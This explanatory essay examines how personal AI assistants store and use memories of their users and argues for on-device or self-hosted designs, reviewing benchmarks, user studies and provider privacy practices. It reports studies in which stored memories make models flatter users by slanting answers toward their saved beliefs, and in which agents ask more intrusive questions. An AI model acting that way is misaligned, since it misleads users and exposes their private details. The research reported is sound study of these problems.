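# Personal AI assistants and privacy: the case for on-device and self-hosted designs

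## What is a personal AI assistant, and what does it remember about its user?

A personal AI assistant is an AI system that answers questions and carries out tasks for one person and adapts to that person over time. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot began as general chatbots and have grown into this role, and Apple released a rebuilt version of its voice assistant, Siri AI, in September 2026. Each runs on a large language model, a program with billions of numerical settings, called parameters, that a company sets by training the model on large amounts of text. The model takes in text, called the prompt, and generates a reply. The provider is the company that runs the model or stores the user's data.

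A trained model holds no running record of the people who use it. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (Loomba and Leong, 2026) explains that talking to a model almost never changes its parameters. Even within one conversation, the application usually resends the earlier messages, or a summary of them, with each new message. So when an assistant seems to remember something, software has usually put that information back into the prompt. An assistant's memory is what it keeps about a user between conversations, and personalisation means changing its answers or actions to fit the information it has about that user.

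### One request, with and without personal data

Suppose a user types "book dinner with my sister". An assistant with no personal data can describe how to book a table and list some well-known restaurants. To do more, it has to ask which city and evening the user has in mind, what the sister eats, how much the user wants to spend, and how to reach her. A patient user could answer all of these questions in two minutes.

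An assistant with access to the user's messages, calendar and past chats searches the messages and finds that the sister is free on Thursday or Friday. The calendar shows a late meeting on Thursday. A friend recommended a restaurant in a message months ago; finding that kind of tip is one of the examples Apple (2026) gave when it announced Siri AI. An old chat about a holiday shows that the user prefers a quiet dinner to a crowded bar, a preference that appears in a demonstration in OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the company's June 2026 account of ChatGPT's memory. A stored note records that the user cannot eat gluten, which the user did not mention in the request. The assistant proposes Friday at the restaurant the friend recommended and, once the user agrees, books the table and writes to the sister.

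The data saved the user some typing and may have kept them from eating bread that would make them ill. To provide this help, the assistant also had to read what the sister and the friend wrote, although neither of them had chosen to use the assistant.

Memory can also make answers worse. In OpenAI's demonstration, a user at home in California asks for takeaway that is still open tonight, and the assistant uses a stale memory of a past trip to list all-night places in Singapore. Loomba and Leong imagine a user with a gluten allergy who asks for a bakery for a friend who loves sponge cake, and a system that wrongly concludes from this that the user's allergy has gone. Once the system saves that mistake, it will affect every later dinner booking, and the user may never see why.

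### Four ways to hold what an assistant knows

The simplest method is a list of saved facts. During or after a conversation the software writes short statements such as "the user is vegetarian" and stores them. When a new conversation starts, it pastes the list into the system prompt, a block of text that the model receives ahead of the user's first message. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, write this as a small formula. If M is the set of stored statements and q is the user's question, the model receives

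p = M ‖ q

where ‖ just means that one text follows the other. System prompts that users have extracted from deployed assistants suggest, on their account, that this is the usual arrangement.

A list like this is easy to read, correct and delete, but every fact in it goes into every prompt, even when it's irrelevant to the question. Pulipaka and colleagues tested 18 models on cases where a stored fact from one part of the user's life should have stayed out of an answer about another. The median model failed on 53% of them. The team had searched for cases that models get wrong, so the figure doesn't estimate how often this happens in ordinary use, but it does show that models are bad at ignoring irrelevant facts in their prompts.

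Lists of saved facts also go out of date. ChatGPT's first memory feature, from April 2024, mostly saved a fact when the user gave a strong cue such as "remember that I'm travelling in July". In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that writes its own account of the user from past chats. The June 2026 version also revises old entries, so that "you're going to Singapore in July" becomes a statement about a past trip. Users no longer have to ask ChatGPT to remember things, which is convenient, but the record also grows without their deciding to add to it.

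With retrieval, the application instead keeps the full text of past conversations or documents, searches them when a question arrives, and copies only the matching passages into the prompt. The search often relies on embeddings, lists of numbers that a model assigns to pieces of text so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. A request for a dinner recommendation can therefore bring up a note about gluten even if the two share no words. Engineers call this technique retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. It can draw on a far larger record than a pasted list can, because only a few passages have to fit in the prompt. But someone has to store the whole record, so years of raw conversation stay on file instead of a page of facts.

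An assistant with live access to connected apps need not build its own store, because it can query the user's mail, calendar or photo library when a request comes in. In *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, Woodward (2026), a Google vice president, describes asking Gemini at a tyre shop for the tyre size of the family's minivan. Gemini suggested an all-weather option because it had found family road trips in Google Photos, read the van's number plate from a picture, and worked out the exact model from Gmail. Live access is the most powerful of these methods for a task like the dinner booking, since calendars and messages already hold most of the answer. It also gives the assistant access to the largest record, because an inbox contains a great deal that its owner never thought of as information for an assistant.

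Information available through one of these methods can remain available through another. Google tells users who want Gemini to forget something from a connected app that they must both disconnect the app and delete the chats where the information came up, because Gemini may still find it in an old chat after the app is disconnected.

Unlike the other methods, fine-tuning changes the model. A developer continues training it on one user's data until its parameters, or a small added set called an adapter, reflect that user's habits or style. The prompt then does not need to include this information, but a fact learned this way is not a separate entry that the user could read, correct or delete. Loomba and Leong point out that saved notes are stored much as they would be in a conventional database, where the usual legal duties on access and deletion can apply.

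Providers routinely train their next shared model on many users' conversations, which people often confuse with fine-tuning a model for one user. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, the company may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models while the setting "Improve the model for everyone" is on. Woodward writes that Google does not train directly on a user's Gmail inbox or photo library, though it does train on prompts and answers after steps to filter or obscure personal data. This training is meant to improve the model for everybody. It raises its own privacy question, but Gemini does not rely on it to find a user's number plate.

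### What the main assistants do in late 2026

ChatGPT combines the first three methods. Depending on the plan and region, it can use saved memories, past chats, uploaded files and content from connected apps such as Gmail. OpenAI sets no separate storage limit on what ChatGPT can draw from past chats. Users can open a summary of what it remembers, but OpenAI says the summary leaves some things out.

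Claude saves its memory as a set of topics, which it updates as the user chats. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, this is on by default for individual users, and paying users can also have Claude search their old conversations by retrieval. Unless the user opts in, Claude does not save topics such as health, religion or politics. It never saves government ID numbers, criminal history, financial account numbers or immigration status, even on request. In the dinner booking example, the default could leave out an allergy because it is a fact about health, even though it is the most important detail for the meal.

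Gemini relies the most on live access to user data. Users can connect Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Photos, YouTube and their Search and Maps history, and Gemini also draws on past chats. Google leaves these connections off by default. At the launch in January 2026, it offered them only to paying subscribers in the United States, with plans to widen access. Copilot's saved memories are on by default, and Microsoft says Copilot can personalise its answers using data that includes chats, profile information and work data from Microsoft 365, its office software.

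Siri AI also searches messages, emails and photos, but its index stays on the phone or computer. None of the five companies mentions fine-tuning a separate model for each customer when describing these features. Judging by their documents, personal memory in the big consumer products is text that software stores and feeds to a shared model when a request comes in.

### Where the model and the memory can sit

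Because memory is text sent to a model, it matters where the text is stored and where the model runs. There are four possible locations for each.

| Place | Who can read the data |
|---|---|
| Ordinary cloud (the provider's servers) | The provider, and anyone who breaks into its systems or can compel it to hand data over |
| Confidential computing (locked hardware in a data centre) | By design, nobody but the user, provided that the hardware and software work as promised |
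| Self-hosted server (at home or rented) | The user; on a rented machine, possibly the hosting company too |
| On-device (the user's phone or computer) | The user, and any person or program that gets into the device |

Most assistants today use the ordinary cloud for both. Encryption offers only limited protection. For example, Anthropic encrypts Claude's memory entries in storage, which protects them if someone steals a disk, but its systems have to decrypt an entry before they can put it into a prompt.

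Confidential computing tries to close that gap with hardware meant to keep even a server's operator from reading the data it processes. Apple designed Private Cloud Compute, which handles Siri requests too demanding for a phone, to meet this goal. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes how the company extended the service to Google's data centres in June 2026. Apple promises to publish the software so that outsiders can inspect it. Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* pointed out that month that until they can, users largely have to trust Apple's claims about the security of the expansion.

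A self-hosted assistant runs on a server that the user controls. It normally needs an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, because companies like OpenAI and Anthropic do not release the parameters of their best models. An on-device assistant runs on the user's phone or laptop. An assistant counts as local only if its model and its memory are each on-device or self-hosted.

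Siri AI keeps its index on the device, but when it sends a request to a larger model on a server, it may have to include some of the personal text so the model can use it. Engineers call this a split design. The user's full collection of messages may never leave the phone, even though the three messages about the user's sister do.

### Two senses of privacy

Whether any of these arrangements protects privacy depends on what the word means. One familiar answer is control. *Re-Reading Westin* (Austin, 2019) quotes the definition in Alan Westin's 1967 book *Privacy and Freedom*, which describes privacy as the claim of people to decide for themselves "when, how, and to what extent" others receive information about them. On this view, a person who chooses to tell a friend a secret loses no privacy. Austin adds that Westin's full account is richer and includes states such as solitude and anonymity.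 Most privacy settings still reflect the short version, including switches that let users turn memory off.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed a different test in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), which ties privacy to the norms of the setting in which people share information. Some norms concern which information is appropriate to the setting, and others concern where it may go afterwards. A blog post on the theory, *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)* (2005), uses the example of medicine, where patients properly describe their physical condition but have no reason to disclose their salary. On Nissenbaum's account, a flow of information is wrong when it breaks the norms of the setting it came from. To judge a flow, one has to know whom the information is about, who sends and receives it, what kind of information it is and on what terms it is shared.

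The two senses of privacy can lead to different conclusions about the dinner booking. Suppose the user's sister wrote in a message that she is pregnant and has told nobody else. The assistant reads the thread and adds to the booking that one guest is pregnant and will not want wine. The user gave the assistant permission to read the messages and book the table, so it is hard to say what control the user has lost. The sister never had any control. By Nissenbaum's test the flow is plainly wrong, because a confidence between siblings has ended up in a restaurant's reservation system. Few people would object if the assistant had passed on an allergy instead, since diners routinely tell kitchens about allergies.

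Moving the assistant onto the user's phone removes the provider from this example, which is a gain in both senses, but the restaurant still gets the message about the pregnancy.

### The argument for local assistants

The case for running personal assistants on the user's own hardware usually appears in pieces. Put together, it looks like this:

1. An assistant serves its user better the more it learns about that user's habits, plans and preferences.
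2. The resulting record is among the most revealing that a person can create, and a provider that holds it can use it, lose it or hand it over in ways that the user does not control.
3. People who care about privacy therefore hold their data back, so those who most want a private assistant are the least willing to give it what it needs (the catch-22).
4. A local assistant can use the same data without giving it to a provider.
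5. What the user gives up in capability is worth less than what the user gains in privacy and in willingness to share.
6. No cloud service, including one built on confidential computing, offers the same protection at a lower cost.

Therefore, personal AI assistants should run on the user's own device or server.

In *How AI's future will echo the rise of the PC*, Ahn (2026) defends something close to this. Ahn, who teaches public policy at the University of Massachusetts Boston, expects large companies to go on training the core models while personalisation moves to people's devices, much as computing moved from mainframes to desks. The data that shapes a personal assistant would then increasingly stay on the device, giving its owner more control over it. Ahn offers a historical parallel but no measurements, and does not discuss confidential computing. That omission is serious because someone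 can accept that the record is dangerous and that people hold data back, and still conclude that a well-built cloud service is good enough. Without the claim about cloud services, the other premises support only the weaker conclusion that local assistants are a good option for people who want them.

Woodward's tyre-shop essay contains an objection to the fourth premise. Google says Gemini has an advantage because Google's servers already hold the user's mail and photos, so personalisation sends nothing sensitive to a new place. The point is self-interested, but it is partly right for Gmail users. A local assistant that reads a Gmail account leaves the mail on Google's servers. It can keep back only what is new: the conversations with the assistant, its conclusions about the user, and the single profile that combines mail, calendar and chat. For Gmail users, the strength of the case for a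 local assistant therefore depends on how much worse that combined record is than the scattered ones companies already hold.

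## How much better does an assistant get when it knows the user?

The argument for local assistants begins with the claim that an assistant becomes more useful as it learns more about its user. If a page of stated preferences worked nearly as well as years of messages, a careful user could give a company only the page, and there would be much less reason to build a local assistant. Researchers have tried to measure the difference, mostly with benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method.

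### What twelve weeks of app records add

The most direct test is *LUNAR* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese payments company Ant Group and Shenzhen University of Advanced Technology. It uses 150 invented users, each with twelve weeks of app records, about 950 per person, on clothing, food, housing and travel. To keep the users lifelike, the team started from anonymised real data. A language model expanded a real person's demographic details into a profile, planned the invented user's weeks, then days, then hours, and wrote individual records using real ones as a guide. The team then deleted the real records. Each user makes two requests, such as planning a trip, changing a train ticket or asking about a hotel room.

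To build a marking scheme, the team first has a model answer the request without any information about the user. Software then looks for records that could have improved that answer and turns them into the scheme. A judge model, GPT-5.1, uses the scheme to score each tested model from 1 to 5 on how many of the user's needs its answer covers and how well it turns them into advice. An impersonal answer scores about 2.

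| Model | No records | All records | Relevant records only | 30 records found by search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash (Google) | 2.25 | 3.90 | 4.02 | 3.13 |
| Kimi-K2.6 (Moonshot) | 2.27 | 3.83 | 4.07 | 3.15 |
| Qwen3-8B (Alibaba) | 2.13 | 2.56 | 3.12 | 2.58 |
| Qwen3-0.6B (Alibaba) | 1.81 | 1.81 | 2.41 | 2.06 |

The jump from 2.25 to 3.90 is good evidence that personal data matters, but the gain depends on the model. Qwen3-8B, which is small enough for a laptop, gains less than half a point from the full record, and Qwen3-0.6B gains nothing.

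All 19 models did better with only the relevant records than with the whole log. In a separate test on 58 requests that each had exactly four relevant records, the strongest models gained most from the first record and less from each one after it. So a single answer needs very little personal data, but nobody knows in advance which records it needs. Gemini Flash scored 3.13 when given the 30 records most similar to the request, well below its score with the whole log, presumably because relevant records don't always resemble the request. Condensing the log into short notes before searching it lowered scores by another 0.21 points on average.

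The breadth of the records also mattered. Some requests draw on several areas of life, as when a travel plan depends on both eating and commuting habits. When Zhang and colleagues supplied records from only one of the relevant areas, Kimi-K2.6's score fell from 4.14 to 3.11.

LUNAR also measures privacy. The judge model rates each answer from 1 to 5 on whether it would make the user uncomfortable, with lower scores for summarising the user's habits at length, bringing in unrelated parts of their life, quoting exact times and places, or guessing at their personality. Models that personalise more tend to score worse on privacy. But with 3.0 as the dividing line on both scales, six models scored high on both, including Kimi-K2.6 and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Four others, including Gemini Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored high on personalisation but low on privacy. Kimi-K2.6 and Gemini Flash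 have almost the same personalisation score, which suggests that an answer can be useful without being intrusive.

This score measures how tactfully a model uses personal information in its answers. Even a model that scores a perfect 5 has received records of twelve weeks of the user's life, and so has whoever runs it. The judge is also imprecise. When three people rated 40 of the answers, their rankings matched its privacy rankings 71% of the time.

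### Longer records, worse answers

LUNAR's twelve weeks are short compared with the years of mail and chat that a real assistant could read. *Long Context, Less Focus* (Gu, 2026) tests what happens as the model's input grows. Its benchmark, PAPerBench, includes a written background for each of about 2,000 invented people, covering their preferences and constraints, which a model then extends from 1,000 tokens up to 256,000. A token is a word or a piece of one, so 128,000 tokens is roughly the length of a novel. The tested model sees the background and a vague request, and has to pick the response that fits the person from five options. Each wrong option has one flaw, such as a missing requirement or an invented detail.

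Every model got worse. Between 1,000 and 128,000 tokens, Gemini 3 Flash fell from 79% correct to 58%, Claude Haiku 4.5 from 70% to 52% and GPT-5.2 from 66% to 49%. These models are about a year old and newer ones may hold up better, but all three officially accept inputs longer than 128,000 tokens, so the text fitted and the models still lost track of it. (The "privacy" half of the benchmark asks models to count and identify phone numbers, addresses and the like in the text. Accuracy fell there as well, but the task shows whether a model can recognise personal data and says little about whether it would leak any.)

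Gu offers a mathematical explanation. A language model reads its input through a mechanism called attention, which takes a weighted average over the tokens. Token *i* gets a relevance score *s*ᵢ and the weight

αᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ)

where the sum runs over all *n* tokens in the input. The weights always add up to 1. If the number of relevant tokens stays fixed while *n* grows, the top of the fraction stays the same size and the bottom keeps growing, so the total weight on relevant tokens shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*. Suppose 100 tokens matter and each counts 50 times as much as an ordinary one. In an input of 1,000 tokens they get about 85% of the weight, and in one of 128,000 they get about 4%.

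The proof covers one attention step whose scores follow the same pattern at any length. Real models stack many attention steps and learn to pick out rare details, which is probably why Gemini 3 Flash lost about a quarter of its accuracy rather than nearly all of it. A longer personal record also tends to contain more relevant information, whereas Gu's longer inputs mostly add distraction.

Other 2026 studies varied the amount of history directly. Most used LaMP, a family of tests in which a model has to match one person's past choices or writing, for example by tagging a film as that person would. In *PersonaFactor* (2026), quality rose quickly with the first few items of history, then leveled off, with small dips that may have come from irrelevant or conflicting preferences. In *MoF* (2026), a method for predicting product ratings worked best with about 128 recent interactions. *Does Every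 User Need a Private LoRA?* (2026) reports 0.806 accuracy from a single past record on one classification task. A stricter measure, which gives rare categories the same weight as common ones, still rose from 0.560 with one record to 0.621 with the full history. The system did this well with one record because it had already learned common patterns from other users.

*Beyond Retrieval* (2026) is the exception. On both of its tasks, the complete history beat every subset of 10 to 50 records chosen by keyword search. This is consistent with LUNAR's result, since in both cases a crude search discarded useful information and a capable model did better with the complete history. Fine-tuning also needs more data. In *Aplaud* (2026), cutting each user's data to a tenth lowered accuracy on one dataset from 0.794 to 0.691, below that of a model with no personal tuning.

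*Less Is Personal* (2026) gives software a rule for deciding how much of a user's history to use. The method starts with an empty profile and considers one record at a time. It adds a record only if the record improves the answer, improves it more than a similar record from somebody else would, and improves it enough to justify the extra text. The method can also leave the profile empty. Comparing against somebody else's record is useful because some of what looks like personalisation is only the benefit of having any relevant example in the prompt.

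### Do people prefer the answers that use their memories?

These scores all come from invented users or from past behaviour. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people judged answers to their own questions. Each participant ran a prompt in their own ChatGPT account to produce an editable profile and a list of 100 recent queries, then added events from the past month. For each query, the researchers retrieved nine relevant memories and had GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5 write one answer using those memories and one without them. The participant chose between the two.

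Under ordinary instructions to use memories where relevant, people preferred the answer with memory 38.7% of the time and the answer without it 41.9% of the time, and the rest were ties. Under instructions to personalise wherever possible, more people preferred the answer without memory, by 49.3% to 34.6%. Under instructions to use memory only if it would clearly improve the answer, people slightly preferred the answer with memory, by 43.3% to 40.6%. People preferred Claude's and GPT's answers with memory, but Gemini's without it.

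The researchers showed each participant only the 15 pairs in which memory had changed the answer most, so these percentages don't describe ordinary use. The study also covered single chat answers and left out sensitive information and errands like booking a table. Within those limits, it seriously challenges the claim that more data means better help, because it tested recent models on real people with their own memories and found almost no benefit.

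It also casts doubt on benchmarks that rely on a judge model. Where participants had a clear preference, they chose the answer with memory 45% of the time. GPT-5.2, acting as judge, chose it 67% of the time, and an off-the-shelf scoring model chose it 81%. LUNAR relies on the same kind of judge, and its marking scheme rewards answers for using the records. The people who checked LUNAR's judge applied the same criteria to strangers' data, so they could not have caught this bias. LUNAR's scores show that good models can work details of a user's life into an answer, but not how much of that the user would want.

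The researchers trained a model on the participants' choices to predict which answer a person would pick, and it was right 72.8% of the time on clear preferences. The strongest predictors that an answer would be picked were more headings and greater length. The next strongest factors were how relevant the memories were to the question and whether the evidence justified the answer's assumptions about the user, with unwarranted assumptions counting against the answer.

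### Leaks between topics, and flattery

Pulipaka and colleagues tested how often facts from one part of a user's life intrude on another. The worst combination was memories about education appearing in answers about health.

The results on flattery were much worse. For example, a user whose saved notes say that pension funds are a swindle might ask for a neutral comparison of ways to save for retirement, and should get the same answer as anybody else. The median model slanted its answer towards the user's stored beliefs in about 97% of 200 such cases, and the best, GPT-5.2, did so in 59%. As with the leaks, the team had picked hard cases and counted a case as a failure if any one of three attempts went wrong. But failures fell substantially when the team switched the memories off, so memory was adding to whatever tendency to flatter the models already had.

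*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) estimates the effect outside worst cases. Adding a memory profile was associated with a 45% increase in undue agreement for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. Raw past conversations had a much smaller effect on these models, at most 12%. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change with either, which suggests that developers can train models to avoid the problem.

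Pulipaka and colleagues tried to fix this by giving the model only the memories that closely resembled the question. As they tightened the filter, leaks between topics fell from 50% to zero and flattery fell from 88% to 14%. But failures to use a memory that would have helped rose from 20% to 97%, so the assistant in effect had no memory.

*Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) kept the memories the same but replaced one long list with groups under headings such as health, work and family, adding new headings where needed. Across seven models, this cut leaks by 8.8 percentage points on average, and failures to use helpful memories fell from 23.3% to 20.7%. Flattery stayed at about 95%. Headings help a model leave work facts out of its answer to a health question, but they can't help when the stored belief is about the topic the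 user is asking about.

### The case for a little of the right data

In *Guardian Angels*, the writer Gwern Branwen (2026) proposes assistants that imitate one user's values and preferences. Branwen has founded a startup to build them, on secure rented servers rather than home machines. Branwen thinks the differences between people in personality and moral values have few dimensions and may take "perhaps kilobits of information" to describe. A kilobit is a thousand bits, and one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If Branwen is right, a few thousand ideal questions would be enough to describe a person this way, and the user wouldn't need to write millions of words first.

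Branwen also argues that an assistant that chooses its questions learns far faster than one that only watches. Suppose the most a user will pay for dinner is between 0 and 100 dollars. The assistant asks whether 50 is too much, then 25 or 75 depending on the answer, and so on. Each answer halves the range, so after *n* questions it is 100/2ⁿ dollars wide, and seven questions fix the limit to within a dollar. An assistant that only watched the user accept or refuse dinners at random prices would need to see about 250 decisions to be as precise.

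These judgements are not very reliable, though. When ten participants in the memory study repeated theirs three days later, they picked the same side only 68% of the time. Branwen also still wants the assistant to have a record of the user. The same essay proposes training the model on all the user's available data, including emails and chat logs, and describes a prototype built on about a gigabyte of Branwen's own text.

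Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, tested the idea that a few questions can go a long way. Their system, CAPE, has to work out how a new user likes things explained. Each task has 20 to 30 possible preferences, such as formal definitions, humour or worked examples, and a typical user cares about two to four of them. CAPE first learns from other people's complete profiles which preferences go together. It represents a new user as a hidden type *z* and revises its beliefs after each answer by Bayes' rule:

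P(*z* | all answers) ∝ P(new answer | *z*) × P(*z* | earlier answers)

It then asks the question it expects will most reduce its uncertainty about *z*. A user who strongly dislikes a conversational tone probably wants formal definitions, so CAPE asks about those next. It can also fill in preferences it never asked about.

The team scored answers on a scale where 0% was a generic answer and 100% was one written with the user's full profile. After five questions CAPE reached 77% to 87%, depending on the subject. A system that asked nothing and assumed everyone had average preferences reached 72% to 82%, so the five questions added four to six points. This is weaker support for Branwen than CAPE's score alone suggests. Choosing the questions cleverly rather than at random saved the user about one question. Most of the gain came from knowing what people in general like, which still requires data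 from other people. The users were also simulations that gave consistent answers.

In the user study in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026), learning from a whole population identified what people care about, such as timing and whether the assistant asks before acting, but not how each person wanted these things handled. An assistant with years of a user's history still needs to ask questions because, as Bose and colleagues point out, a task may depend on a preference that has never come up.

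An assistant's questions can also put privacy at risk. *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (2026) studies agents that carry out tasks on websites and can ask something now because it will help later, such as a seat preference during a hotel booking. Agents that asked good questions did better than agents that asked none. When the researchers removed the penalty for asking about sensitive matters, the questions became more intrusive. The measured risk from what users disclosed rose from 0.058 to 0.092, while the measure of benefit changed by only 0.007.

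### What an interview can and cannot predict

If a few kilobits really could describe a person, a good interview should let a model predict what that person would say. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer talked with each of them for about two hours, and a model then answered a national survey of social attitudes as that person. In the updated version of the study, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, the model matched 60.4% of a person's answers when it had only their demographic details and 69.4% when it had the interview. Adding the person's answers to other survey questions raised this to 72.8%. Two weeks later, the participants themselves matched only 79.5% of their own earlier answers, so the full set of data achieved about two-thirds of the possible improvement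 over demographics alone. The same data did not improve predictions of how people behaved in games with real money.

Su, Liu and Hu (2026), in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, found a similar limit in predicting moral choices. After an hour-long interview, 46 people answered 25 questions about everyday dilemmas with no right answer. GPT-5 predicted 40.0% of their answers with the full transcript and 39.2% with no information about them, while guessing the most common answer gave 40.7%. In 85% of the wrong predictions, an auditing model found nothing in the transcript pointing to the person's actual choice. The interviews did make GPT-5 much better at guessing people's personality types.

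Branwen could reply that these were the wrong questions, because the interviewer was exploring character and not trying to predict responses to the dilemmas. That may be so, but it would mean that a compact description of a person's traits won't tell an assistant what they would do in a particular case. The assistant would have to ask about the case itself, most simply by asking the user what to do.

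### Which kinds of help need a long record

The dinner booking from the previous section contains both kinds of information. The user can state the gluten allergy and the preference for quiet rooms in two lines, and will want them applied to every restaurant. The same is true of the tone of answers, the level of detail and most standing tastes. For ordinary conversation and advice, a short list of stated preferences and an occasional question probably provide most of the benefit. The memory study suggests that going beyond that makes answers worse.

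An assistant can't infer the friend's restaurant tip from anything else about the user, because the tip isn't a trait. Asking the user wouldn't help either, because they have forgotten it. The same is true of the tyre size of a van or the date of an old repair. For facts like these, the value of a record comes from its length, because nobody can predict which message will matter.

To act across apps, an assistant needs data from different parts of the user's life more than it needs a long history. To find an evening when both sisters are free, it needs this week's calendar and the latest messages, and five years of either would add little. LUNAR's results are consistent with this, as its models scored about a point lower when they had access to only one of the relevant areas of a user's life. When a task depends on a hard personal choice, neither a record nor an interview has yet proved very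 useful, and the assistant should ask the user.

An assistant that learns more about its user gets better at finding things and running errands, but the case that it gets better at most conversation is weak. This makes the privacy problem worse in one respect, because the tasks that need the most data need complete messages, calendars and photos. These are the hardest data to share with a company, since they include details about other people and things the user has long forgotten are there.

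## What can happen to a personal record that a company holds?

The GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, entitles people to a copy of the personal data that a company holds about them. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) relied on this right to study ChatGPT's memory in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*. Eighty regular users, about a third of them American, requested their files from OpenAI and donated them to the study. The files contained 2,050 saved memories from 65 of the 80 people.

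In 84 cases, or 4%, the user had typed something like "remember" or "note that". ChatGPT saved the other 96% unprompted. A keyword search misses some indirect requests, but it would have to miss a great many to change the conclusion that most were saved unprompted.

By the team's count, 28% of the entries contained personal data as the GDPR defines it, most often a name or a detail of the person's economic or social position. This is a narrow reading of the law, since every entry is stored in somebody's account and so arguably all of them are personal data. About 7% fell into the law's special categories, such as health, religion and political opinions, although OpenAI's stated policy was not to save sensitive information unless the user asked. Among the people who had any memories, about a third had health information stored. A language model classified the entries and agreed with human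 checkers 74% of the time, so these shares are approximate.

A larger group of entries, 52%, recorded something about the user's mind, such as what they wanted, believed or planned. One example from the study is a note that a user fears failure, particularly in big career decisions. Most entries closely matched what the user had written. The study covered only these short notes, not the fuller account that OpenAI's software now writes from past chats.

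People choose what to type into a chatbot, but an assistant with live access also reads their calendars, contacts and photos. In *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026) tested how much a model can work out from such data. They had 465 American adults install an app that sent their calendar, contacts, current location and ten of their photos to a university server. Two of Meta's open-weight Llama models then produced five guesses about each person in under three minutes on average.

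Participants rated 49% of the guesses fully accurate and another 17% somewhat accurate. Some accurate guesses were easy, such as that a person owned a home in the suburbs, but the models also correctly worked out that one participant had ADHD and which drug they took for it. For another participant, they produced a car insurance policy number. They inferred one pregnancy from a calendar entry with a name and the word "ultrasound". About a quarter of the guesses concerned the user "or someone close to them", so the participants had exposed their friends and relatives too.

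The team designed the app to look for sensitive information. It favoured photos from folders with names like "private", and the prompts asked for sensitive conclusions. An assistant that books dinners has no such instructions, but whoever holds the same data can run the same prompts, with better models and more than ten photos. Wrong guesses can also do harm, and 18% of the app's guesses were extremely inaccurate. Several overestimated a participant's income because of their neighbourhood.

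### Eleven preferences are enough to single someone out

Companies often promise to strip names from personal data before anyone else sees it. A short calculation shows why that may not be enough. If a fact about a person has probability *p*, learning it gives log₂(1/*p*) bits of information. A preference with eight equally likely values therefore carries log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Eleven such preferences, if they are independent of one another, carry 33 bits, and

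2³³ ≈ 8.59 billion

which is more than the world's population of about 8.3 billion. There are more possible profiles than people.

That does not quite make everyone unique, because people would fall into the profiles at random and some would share one. About 38% of people would have a profile to themselves with eleven preferences, 89% with twelve, and over 98% with thirteen. Someone who already knows which town of 30,000 a user lives in needs only about five preferences to identify the user about as reliably as eleven would worldwide.

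The short list of stated preferences that works well for ordinary conversation may be enough to identify the person it describes. Branwen's compact description of a person, at a thousand bits or more, has about thirty times the information needed to do that.

Real preferences are not independent, though, which is why CAPE could fill in some that it never asked about. Suppose a user's earlier answers make one value of the next preference 50% likely, and the other seven share the rest equally. That preference then carries about 2.4 bits on average instead of 3. Eleven such preferences add up to about 26 bits, so around 90 people in the world would share each profile.

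Some values are also more common than others. If 90% of people share a preference, learning that a user shares it gives only 0.15 bits, whereas learning that they hold a particular one of the seven rare preferences gives about 6. People with unusual tastes are therefore much easier to find. Even a unique profile has no name attached until somebody matches it against another source that records the same preferences alongside a name, such as a shopping account or a public social media page.

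### The company's own uses: training, review and advertising

When a provider trains a model on users' chats, the model may memorise parts of them. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which researchers got GPT-2, a 2019 model, to reproduce real names and phone numbers.

People may also read the chats. OpenAI has said that its software scans conversations for signs of danger and passes some of them to human reviewers. In September 2026, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action alleging that workers at outside companies read millions of conversations without the users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. No court has yet tested that claim.

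Advertising gives a provider a reason to study what chats reveal. In October 2025 Meta announced that from mid-December it would use people's conversations with its AI features to choose the ads and posts they see. In February 2026 OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT with American users on its free and cheapest plans. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they do not share conversations with advertisers or sell them data, according to The Washington Post's *Your boss, tech companies and police can read your chatbot conversations*. That promise offers some protection, but a provider can keep it and still use chats for advertising. The advertiser describes the customers it wants, and the provider uses the chats to find them without sharing any.

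A complaint filed in California in May accuses OpenAI of putting tracking code in ChatGPT that sent users' queries and identifiers to Meta and Google as they typed, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT sued over secret data transfers to Meta and Google* (2026). In August OpenAI asked a judge to throw out a privacy suit, arguing that the plaintiff had agreed to terms that expressly tell users their prompts "may be disclosed to third parties", according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026). Nine months earlier OpenAI's security chief had written to users that "Your private conversations are yours".

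### Orders to keep chats and to hand them over

The security chief was writing about *The New York Times*, which sued OpenAI in December 2023 over the use of its articles. ChatGPT users are not parties to the case, but its judges have repeatedly decided what happens to their chats.

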